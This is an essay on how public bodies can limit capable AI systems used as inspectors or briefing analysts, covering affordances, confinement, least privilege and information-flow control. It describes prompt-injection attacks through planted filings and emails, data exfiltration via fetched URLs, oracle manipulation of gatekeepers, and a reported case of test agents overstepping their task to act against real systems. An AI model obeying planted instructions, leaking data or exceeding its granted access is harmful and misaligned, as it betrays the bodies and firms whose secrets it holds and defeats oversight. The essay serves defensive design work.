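# Limiting what capable AI systems may do in governance work

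## What is being limited, and why

Public bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence for work that officials used to do themselves, such as reading company filings, looking for signs of fraud and drafting advice. Many of the newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text or computer code on request. *Governance-support AI* is AI that inspects, analyses, drafts or advises for a public or international body that still makes the decisions itself. Such AI can still do harm before an official decides anything if it has access to secret files or an official database.

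A body worried about this can choose a weaker model, or use a strong one and restrict what it can read, remember, send and do. These restrictions change the model's surroundings and leave the model itself unchanged, so it helps to distinguish what a model is able to do from what its surroundings let it do.

### Capability and affordance

A model's *capability* is what it could do if nothing stopped it. An *affordance* is an action or source of information that a deployed model's environment makes available to it, such as a search engine, a folder of documents or an email account. This form of the distinction comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. In one of the paper's examples, a model could browse the web but has no internet connection. It has the "absolute" capability to browse but lacks the "contextual" one, which covers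 only what the system could do now with the affordances it has.

Suppose a financial regulator installs the same model twice. In the first installation, staff use it through a chat window with no tools. The model can write a letter to a bank or a database query, but a person has to send the letter or run the query. In the second, the model runs as an agent, which means that surrounding software carries out the actions its output calls for and returns the results to it, repeating until the task ends. The regulator has given this agent a staff login for the filings database and an email account, so it can run the query and send the letter without any retraining. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an external service can execute an operation that the model could otherwise only describe.

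Even a system confined to a chat window has one affordance, since a person reads its replies and may act on them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) warns that more advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them further access. A system can also use one affordance to gain another without human help. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator. A more worrying case, from Stix and colleagues, is a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and can therefore raise its own level of access. A body that counts only the affordances it granted will miss others, which is one reason to audit every proposal to change a system's affordances, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend.

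Stix and colleagues also discuss permissions. A system may be able to read posts on a social media site but not be authorised to publish any. If the site's software blocks the system's posts, the affordance is gone. If the model has only been instructed not to publish, the affordance remains, and the body is relying on the model to obey.

Other authors use these words differently, so an official comparing documents has to check how each one defines them. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" for the actions an agent can take with its tools and "affordances" for its components and design, nearly the reverse of their meanings here. In older computer security, a "capability" is an unforgeable token that proves its holder may open a file. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy that is closer to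 the one here. Under that definition, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

Although capability is what makes a model dangerous, Stix and colleagues focus on affordances because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a serious loss of control, or at what level. A governance body can list what its system can open and send without settling that question. Stix and colleagues accept that every restriction makes the system less useful by removing something it could have done for its users. They expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the limits over time.

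### Why the work needs secrets

Some governance tasks need no confidential data. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (Sebi), the country's market regulator, has an AI tool that checks advertisements for misleading claims, and a leak from it would do little damage. Sebi's investigators also have an application called InfoMerge, which does need confidential data. Tiwari reports in *From trades to balance sheets, Sebi widens its AI-powered surveillance net* that InfoMerge analyses customer-identity records and trade logs for suspicious patterns, writes summary reports, and generates summonses and case notes.

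The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) likewise wants to become an "agentic regulator" and plans to have generative AI review documents that firms submit, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). It is also building tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that come under its anti-money-laundering remit in 2028. In the United States, examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced plans in October 2026 to use AI to detect patterns across complex datasets, though Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) notes that they named no specific tools and gave no dates. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in March 2026 that algorithmic detection cannot replace the judgment of commissioners and staff or be the sole basis of an enforcement action, according to Mondaq's summary, *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*.

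The need for secrecy is even greater between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. Checking compliance mostly means identifying which models, data and code a developer used and then testing them, but these are what a developer most wants to protect from theft.

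### An inspector and a briefing analyst

Two imagined systems serve as running examples. The first is an AI auditor that checks whether a developer's private code meets an agreed rule. A foreign verifier wants to know the answer but will not take the developer's word for it, and the developer will not share the code. The auditor therefore reads the code and answers the verifier's questions with yes or no. The developer is usually called the *prover*, the party whose data are under inspection.

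*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a domestic version. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The regulator and the business agree on a model, a fixed prompt and two permitted outputs, YES and NO, and the model then reads the business's code. The model must retain nothing afterwards, information must flow only along the agreed path, and both sides must be able to trust the model to be competent and honest. The paper judged all three conditions only partly achievable as of January 2025.

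Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype of a design that puts an AI auditor inside a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected area that shields running code and data from the machine's owner. The auditor can return only true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron tested the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. One question was whether the code did what its paper described. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system answered no for all 21. The processor lacked the necessary security features, so Rowstron emulated the protected hardware. The experiment therefore tested how well an AI auditor reads code, but provides little evidence about how secure the protected area is. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a similar design with extra protection for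 sensitive inputs and a way for several parties to verify the result.

The other example is a briefing analyst, which resembles what the FCA and the SEC have in mind. It works inside a financial regulator, reads the confidential filings of many firms, and writes advice on which of them deserve a closer look. An official reads the briefing and decides. The analyst needs to read widely and to answer in prose rather than with yes or no, so the inspector's tightest restrictions would not work for it.

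### Four sources of failure

Either system can make unintended errors, such as misreading a filing or overlooking a function in the code. Stix and colleagues call this "pure malfunction" and expect some of it to persist even if researchers learn to give AI systems exactly the goals intended. Rowstron's wrong-paper test gives a rough idea of how much the verdicts can vary. Three of the five questions concerned the code alone (whether it seemed complete, whether it was of production quality, whether its cryptography was correct), so swapping the paper should have made no difference, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases, which seems plausible, but a developer facing sanctions would want to know that a second run might reverse the verdict.

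An outsider can also plant instructions. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material a model reads, which it may follow as if its operator had given them. A developer could use a code comment to tell the inspector to ignore errors, and a firm could do the same in a filing that the briefing analyst will read. Rowstron concedes that the auditor cannot avoid such text, because it has to read the files to judge them. The design relies on a signed record of everything the auditor read, so that a developer who cheats leaves proof. That may deter a company that fears being taken to court, but it would probably deter a hostile state less.

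The model's supplier, or the operator of the computers it runs on, may also want the data or want to bias the advice. Rowstron's auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This kept the code from the verifier but not from Google. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise, accepted because outside models gave better results. In a dispute between states, sending data to an outside model could make the arrangement fail, because one side's own companies may have built the model.

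Finally, a model's goals, and therefore its actions, may depart from what its developers or users intended. Researchers call this *misalignment*. Stix and colleagues treat it as an open scientific problem with several proposed causes and no reliable remedy yet. They do not estimate how likely it is.

Limits on access are attractive because a body can use them without knowing why a system might misbehave. An AI briefing analyst with no email account cannot email a filing to a journalist, whether it would have done so because of confusion, a planted command, a supplier's back door or a goal of its own. Limits on access do not stop the system from giving a wrong answer, because it gives its answers through a channel the body has approved.

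A body setting up either system would fix its limits in roughly this order:

1. It decides which documents and databases the model can open for the task in hand.
2. It clears the model's working memory after each session, so that nothing from one case can influence a later one or turn up in it.
3. It isolates the computer the model runs on, so that data cannot leave for the supplier or anyone else.
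4. It fixes the form of the answer, which for the inspector means a yes or a no and for the analyst perhaps a template with set headings.
5. It requires *sign-off*, a named person's approval, before any output or action takes effect.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists worked out much of this fifty years ago for a different kind of untrusted program. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the program can open only the files it needs, it can harm the customer by doing the job badly or by passing the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

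Lampson listed ways a program could leak a customer's data. It could store the data until the program's owner next called it, write them to a file, or encode them in the bill for its services. It could also vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program could read as a message. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which were not meant to carry information, *covert channels*, and suggested that a customer who found one too expensive to close might settle for a limit on how much information it could carry.

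Lampson first required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Banning it from calling any other program would then be enough to prevent leaks, but Lampson thought such a ban quite impractical. He instead let a confined program call only programs that the customer trusts or that are themselves confined. So if an inspector consults a model on a supplier's computers, how well the inspector is confined depends on how trustworthy the supplier is. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, rather than part of the program itself, which is close to the distinction between affordance and capability. Confinement guaranteed only against leaks, and some programs that worked when free would stop working under it.

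Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gathered the young field's design principles, of which *least privilege* matters most here. It holds that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005). Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mainly to limit the damage from accident or error, so the principle applies even when nobody suspects the program of bad intent. Under it, the briefing analyst would have access only to the filings in the archive that are relevant to the current question.

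This earlier approach to limiting programs fits language models less well in two ways. A language model takes in its instructions and its documents as the same kind of text, so a line in an employee's file could change its task, which would not happen with an ordinary payroll program. Its errors can also be harder to prove. Lampson's customer could show the wrong output as proof, but a verifier who cannot see the code cannot tell the inspector's mistaken yes from a correct one, and a briefing can steer an official towards the wrong firm without containing a false statement.

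## Choosing between a weaker model and a restricted strong one

A body that wants to use AI as an inspector or briefing analyst has to choose a model before it can decide what that model may read. It could use a small or specialised model that lacks the abilities the body fears, try to remove those abilities from a general model, or keep a strong model intact and restrict the environment it runs in. A cautious body may combine these approaches, but they guard against different risks, and an official would check them in different ways.

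### A small or specialised model

The main appeal of a weak model is that if it cannot write a working cyberattack, no user can get one from it, even when an administrator has granted permissions by mistake. A small model can also run on the body's own computers, so staff don't have to send filings to a supplier. If the model is very simple, staff can see which inputs led to a result.

Many consequential decisions about people already rest on simple models. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most use decades-old statistical techniques and a few hand-picked inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because testers struggle to anticipate how a complicated model will behave in use. Their example is a hospital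 tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but was missing when the tool had to make a real prediction.

For a narrow question, a simple tool may be enough. A regulator that only wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted could start with a conventional code scanner and might not need a language model. Checking whether a program does what its documentation describes is harder, since the inspector has to understand both and compare them. Rowstron relied on a stronger outside model for this kind of work. The briefing analyst probably needs even more general ability, because firms describe the same problem in different words and some do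 not want the regulator to notice it.

A weak model therefore misses more violations and raises more false alarms, and how many more depends on the task. A body can measure the difference by running a small model and a strong one on closed cases with known outcomes. It should avoid repeating Epic's mistake, because old case files often contain the investigators' conclusions.

A weak model also leaves some dangers in place, such as copying a confidential filing into an email, which takes very little ability. There is also little reason to expect a weaker model to resist prompt injection better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.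 Sol is not a small model, so this comparison does not settle whether small models are safer, but it is evidence against choosing an older model on the assumption that it must be safer.

### Removing abilities from a general model

In the position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue for hard limits on what AI systems can do, which should hold in any context and even under attack. Their "capability control" includes methods that change the model itself, either through its training data or after its initial training, and guardrails that restrict a deployed system's surroundings.

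A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns the unwanted skill. This requires finding almost every example that contributes to the skill, and tracing a skill back to particular data is still an open research problem. The model may also work out the missing knowledge from harmless material. If the skill survives, the developer has to filter again and retrain, which is expensive. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work suggesting that filtering can make later control harder, because the model ends up with a poorer internal representation of what it should avoid. They also cite work that treats filtering as an important part of building models that resist tampering.

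Changing a trained model is cheaper but tends to hide a skill rather than remove it. Developers commonly show the model examples of refusals or reward it for answers that people prefer. Siddiqui and colleagues call the result *suppression*, because a determined user can often still bring the skill out. *Unlearning* goes further and is meant to erase the influence of chosen examples while keeping everything else, but traces often remain and the skill can return, sometimes by accident.

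This makes removal hard to verify. If the model fails a test of the unwanted skill, the skill may be gone or the test may have been too easy. A serious check needs people with access to the model's weights to try to restore the skill, through both clever prompts and further training. If they fail, that is some evidence that the developer removed it. A ministry that rents a model over the internet usually cannot run this check and would have to rely on the supplier's report.

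Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment training. They point to models that refuse harmless requests. The conjecture is difficult to test because developers normally train for alignment and capability control at the same time.

A larger problem for governance work is deciding which skill to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues use the example of detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. The briefing analyst could lose that without getting worse at its job, but the regulator would be little safer from a leaked filing or a slanted summary. An analyst can cause those harms just by reading and writing, which its job requires. A similar problem arises with an inspector that looks for security flaws, because knowing what an exploitable flaw looks like is a large part of knowing how to exploit it.

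Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that whether a capability does harm depends on context the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Giving it enough information to judge would mean sharing more of the user's private data, contrary to least privilege. Removing capabilities seems most useful as an addition to other limits, for dangerous skills that the task never requires.

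### Keeping the strong model and restricting it

A model's permissions are easier to examine than its skills. An official can read the list of accounts and databases open to the model, withdraw access to any of them the same day, and then try the forbidden action from the model's own account to see whether the software blocks it. The computer security trade publication SC Media points out that the scope of a model's tools depends on configuration rather than on the model's behaviour. It recommends setting that scope for each task and revoking access when the task is done.

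Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption, wrote the FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* partly in response to the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. He proposes that every agent a US agency buys come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, the networks and data it can reach, whether it can run code or contact outsiders, and what it may do without approval. Systems with more authority would face stricter controls. AI that reads approved information and proposes outputs would need only ordinary privacy and review controls. An agent that takes reversible actions would get short-lived credentials and a full log. One that can alter important records or write to outsiders without review would first need an independent evaluation.

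The briefing analyst is hard to place on this ladder. It takes no action, so it sits on the lowest rung, but it reads many firms' confidential filings, and ordinary privacy controls seem too weak for that. A regulator that adopted this scheme would do better to rank what a system can read separately from what it can change.

Restrictions can also be tightened quickly, as the UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2026. It had given agents internet access during a cybersecurity test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went well beyond their task and used that access to act against real systems. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned the evaluations. It reported the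 incident in August and resumed most testing around the start of October. No one had to retrain a model, which supports the case for restricting a model's surroundings. But the institute learned that the permission was too wide only after the agents had affected real people.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply the theory behind this approach. They distinguish capability from *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think society can still prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They would do this with least privilege, regular audits, reversible actions and fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. They also suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. They are sceptical of leaving safety to the model's own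 training, and of having a person approve every decision, because they expect that person would often approve without proper review.

Since some harms will get through anyway, Kapoor and Narayanan also want institutions that can absorb and adapt to them, which they call *resilience*. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For a financial regulator, resilience might mean keeping staff who can analyse filings without the AI, and being able to reopen decisions that relied on a bad briefing.

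This position supports the briefing analyst better than the inspector. *AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI, partly because the capabilities involved are classified, and an inspector working between rival states may face similar conditions. The essay also relies on a forecast that AI will not become much more capable than people working with AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the claim that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

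### The argument from confinement

Earlier researchers asked whether people could safely use an AI much more intelligent than themselves by confining it and only asking it questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) defines an *oracle* as an AI that can affect the outside world only by answering questions through a single channel. Both the inspector and the briefing analyst are modest oracles in this sense.

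Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that an oracle may be safer than other kinds of highly general AI. The same work is a source for the main worry about oracles. As *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* summarises it, an oracle might manipulate or bribe its questioners, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose effects on the world eventually lead to its release. On this view, the barrier has to withstand everything the system can do through it, including through answers that the rules allow.

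Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the people guarding such a system would be the weak point. In 2002 he tested this twice in a private text chat. He played the AI, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could release it. Each conversation had to last at least two hours, and the gatekeeper would receive $10 in the first test and $20 in the second for not releasing the AI. Both volunteers released it. Yudkowsky has never revealed how he persuaded them, and he calls the results anecdotal.

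Two volunteers playing a game with little at stake cannot show how officials would behave. The rules Yudkowsky wrote afterwards also forbid the gatekeeper to consult anyone, whereas a regulator can require several people to agree. Neither running example needs such a gatekeeper. The verifier receives only yes-or-no answers from the inspector and does not converse with it, and the official who reads the briefing does not need the authority to widen the analyst's access.

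Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky about persuasion. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticise studies in which subjects lose little or nothing by giving way, such as one where people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. If they are right, an AI should have difficulty talking a guard into opening the box.

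It would be much easier to mislead the reader of a briefing. An official who inspects the wrong firm on the analyst's advice gives up nothing and may never learn of the mistake. This looks more like the persuasion in the studies that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, where people give up little by being persuaded. So even if their prediction is correct, it might do little to reassure the regulator.

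*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to study untrustworthy advice. A chess player receives suggestions from an AI that may secretly want the player to lose. This is likely enough that always ignoring the AI would be better than always obeying it, and the question is whether the player can do better than either. Presumably the answer depends on what the player can check. Even a weak player can verify a short forced checkmate once someone points it out, but may be unable to judge a quiet move whose purpose appears much later. Likewise, an official can open two filings and confirm that the figures disagree, but can't tell from a briefing alone that the analyst left out a third firm.

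Miller and colleagues also mention a proposed remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*, which is rewarded only when no human sees its answer, so it should gain nothing by shaping its answers to influence readers. A regulator could not easily apply this to a finished commercial model, because the supplier has already decided what to reward. Miller and colleagues consider oracles only moderately promising and expect them to work for a short time at best. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) takes the middle position that confinement may be infeasible for a highly intelligent system but still useful for more limited ones.

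### What rising capability does to a fixed limit

In 2026 it became harder to assume that current models were limited enough for ordinary barriers to contain them. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its then-unreleased model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it released the model broadly two days later. "Critical" here means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

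The phrase "with the right tools and access" supports restricting a model's environment, because the danger depends on what the model can reach. But most such restrictions are software, which Astra is good at breaking. OpenAI adopted stricter isolation and wider monitoring for its internal work with Astra and similar models.

Tests by the AI Security Institute show how quickly new models can overcome defences that stopped an earlier one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber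 Security Centre cautioned that the results do not show that a model could get past a capable security team, and noted that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

A ministry with a network like Zero Energy could therefore have tested its limits with Sol, found them sound, and then lost much of that assurance by installing the next model, without anyone changing a setting. It also cannot count on monitoring to make up the difference. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

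Some limits should hold up better than others as models get stronger. A stronger model may learn to get around a filter on its outgoing messages, but it has far fewer ways to reach a database that nobody has connected to its machine. So the stronger the model, the more a governance body should prefer withholding a tool or access entirely over providing it with conditions.

### Settling the choice for a given task

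Neither argument wins for every task. A body can usually choose by answering these questions, preferably before a supplier has shown it a demonstration:

- Does a small model, or an ordinary program, do well enough on closed cases? If so, the body should use it, and should still restrict its access, since even a weak model can leak a file. This could well be the answer for an inspector with one narrow rule to check.
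- Does the task use the ability that worries the body? If it does not, removing that ability is worthwhile extra protection. If it does, as with an inspector that hunts for security flaws, removal would damage the work.
- Is the greater danger a leak or a wrong answer? Restricting surroundings does much more against leaks. A body that mainly fears wrong answers gains more from a better model and better checking.
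- Can the person who receives the answer check it without redoing the whole job? The briefing analyst is easiest to justify when it points to particular pages that an official can open, and hardest when the official relies on it to clear the firms it does not mention.
- Could the model defeat the software that confines it, and would anyone notice? A body that does not know should choose a weaker model or give the strong one fewer connections, and should ask again whenever the supplier changes the model.

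## Deciding what the model may read

Once a body has chosen a model, it has to decide which records the model may read. Under the principle of least privilege, the model can read only the records its current task needs, but someone still has to work out which records those are.

### From a question to a permission

The easiest way to decide what the model may read is to start from the questions the body wants answered. Suppose a regulator wants to know which insurers raised their dividends while their reserves were falling. The briefing analyst needs a few years of reserve and dividend figures, and perhaps the notes that explain them. It does not need customer complaints or letters from whistleblowers, even if the same archive holds them. The regulator can grant access to those figures and let it expire when the task ends. If four insurers fit that description, an official can open more files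 on those four.

Limiting what the model may read works less well for the inspector. An inspector checking whether a business stores passwords unencrypted can't look only at the login code, because a logging function elsewhere could be saving a copy of every password. If the prover decides which files are relevant, it can leave out the one that breaks the rule. The inspector may therefore have to read all the code, and the parties then have to rely on restricting what the inspector may output.

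In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and credentials that expire when the job is done. An agent that uses an official's login can open everything that official can, perhaps including files from an earlier post. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in October, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026).

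A separate identity is not enough if the agent's rights are too broad. In a hypothetical scenario from the guidance, an agent that installs software updates can write almost anywhere on an organisation's devices. A malicious insider from outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this and nothing checks whether the insider has the same right. A regulator's software should check both the agent's permissions and the user's, so that a junior official cannot use the analyst to read a file that the official could not open directly.

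The software should also check permission at every request. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation approves a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using its old approvals to reach sensitive account functions. Checking each request lets the body withdraw access during a task. Expiry dates also help, because permissions tend to grow when nobody has to renew them.

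### What read-only access leaves open

A model with *read-only access* can open records but cannot change or delete them. This keeps the archive accurate, but the model could still leak secret records by copying them.

Some tools that appear only to read also send data out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent can look up her account number and fetch web pages. The email contains instructions to fetch a page from the attacker's site with her account number in the address. If the agent follows them, the attacker receives the number as part of the request. A web search carries a similar risk, since the search company sees the query.

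A leak like this can happen only if a model reads secrets, reads text from an untrusted outsider, and can send information out. The briefing analyst has to read both secrets and filings written by the firms under supervision, so the regulator can prevent the leak only by blocking the analyst's ways of sending information out. It can withhold email and web access. It should also strip links from the briefings, because a link's address could carry a secret to an outside site when the official clicks on it.

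### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In that attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, instructions and data alike, so prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix.

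David C suggests treating the model as a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that someone who lacks its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks designers should limit the damage. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

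This rule affects the two running examples very differently. The inspector reads code that the prover wrote, and the prover may already see all of it, so the rule doesn't restrict what the inspector reads. While the briefing analyst reads one bank's filing, however, it should have only that bank's privileges, and no bank may read its competitors' confidential filings. Taken strictly, the rule forbids one model from reading two banks' filings together, which is much of what the regulator wants the analyst to do.

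Newer models are much better at ignoring planted instructions, but some attacks still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Anthropic's later model Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios, though on a more general test attackers had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. Attackers are improving too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that substantially outperformed human testers at planting instructions in material that agents read.

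These rates may not carry over to filings. The competitors could watch the whole conversation and adjust their attacks, whereas a firm sends in a filing and sees little of what happens next. But a firm could practise on the same commercial model beforehand. And if the analyst reads thousands of filings with other firms' secrets in its working memory, even a very low rate is worrying, so limits outside the model are still needed.

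### Removing the ways out in time

Dongol has given a computer-checked proof that one such limit works under stated conditions. A trusted program fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from outsiders. At the first untrusted document, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an attacker could use through planted instructions. Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The proof shows that an attacker who sees the content and order of outgoing messages learns nothing more from the real agent than from the imaginary one.

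The timing of the withdrawal matters. If an agent reads an outsider's email and then a secret before it loses the ability to send, text planted in the email can make it send the secret. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the secret is still too late if the agent's memory already holds something confidential. Dongol shows that only withdrawal before the first untrusted document is safe in every case the proof covers. For the regulator, this means removing outgoing tools before the analyst opens its first filing, even if that filing contains nothing secret.

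The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single action. It does not cover agents that choose every step as they go, or leaks through the timing of messages. The drawback is that an agent cannot send anything after it has read untrusted material. This hardly matters for an analyst whose draft goes through a fixed internal route to one official. But an agent that reads a firm's filing could not then write to the firm with questions, so a person or a separate system would have to do the writing.

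### Information-flow control

When a task needs both secrets and a way to send, the body can set rules on what may go where. *Information-flow control* means enforcing such rules outside the model, according to the sensitivity of the data. It works like this:

1. The body labels each record, either with a level such as "public" or "secret" or with a list of the people who may read it.
2. Software carries the labels along. Anything the model writes takes the strictest combination of the labels on what it has read. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one filing, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.
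3. Before the system sends or saves anything, the software compares its label with the destination.
4. If the destination has weaker protection than the label requires, the software blocks the action.

The comparison in step 3 follows the *Bell–LaPadula rule*, which David Bell and Leonard La Padula set out in 1973. It forbids a program that has read secrets from writing to a lower level, because the program is not trusted to leave the secrets out. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) state the rule as a condition on a source *s* and a destination *d*, under which data may flow only if C(*s*) ≤ C(*d*), where C is the level of confidentiality. They add a second condition, I(*s*) ≥ I(*d*), where I is the level of trustworthiness, so that text from an unreliable source cannot influence an action that requires reliable input. For example, a bank account number from an unknown sender's email should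 not determine where a payment goes.

The briefing analyst can satisfy the confidentiality condition fairly easily, because its briefing carries the labels of all the filings it has read and goes to an official who may read them all. The inspector breaks the condition every time it answers, because its yes or no depends on secret code and goes to a foreign verifier who has no right to see that code. The parties have to agree on an exception, which security researchers call *declassification*, and they will want a limit on how much the answers can leak about the code.

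A well-known drawback of labels is that once an agent has read something secret, everything it produces afterwards counts as secret too, including harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this *label creep* in simulated teams of agents, without running any language models. They used the share of steps that ran under a secret label as a stand-in for lost usefulness. This share was lowest in teams where every agent could talk directly to every other. Sending everything through a coordinator raised it, by about five percentage points in one set of runs. Keeping the secret-reading tools with a few agents lowered it. But labels spread even in the ideal arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design cannot replace some form of declassification.

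### Separating the planner from the documents

Several recent designs reduce this drawback by hiding untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model requests the emails, but the software stores their text and gives the planner only a placeholder for it. The planner then has a second model, which has no tools, read the text and write a summary. The software stores the summary behind another placeholder, which the planner uses to send it to the colleague the user named. Text planted in an email can spoil the summary, but it cannot change the recipient, because the planner never sees that text.

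In some tasks, the planner must know what a document contains before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues let the planner send the second model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A planted instruction can still produce a false yes, but the fixed answers leave no way to send the planner instructions for leaking a file. The briefing analyst could work the same way. Each bank's filing would go to its own model, which would have no tools and would return a few figures and yes-or-no answers. A separate model would then compare the results. This comes close to David C's rule, since the model that reads one bank's filing sees no other bank's secrets. However, the comparing model would miss anything the questions didn't cover.

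Girrens and Wang's SPA is stricter. Its planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs, and software checks the whole plan against the labels. If the plan breaks a rule, the system stops and the planner can't try again. They tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on 97 simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks, and in 949 further runs with planted attacks. The label checks cut the number of successful attacks from four to zero, but they also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%.

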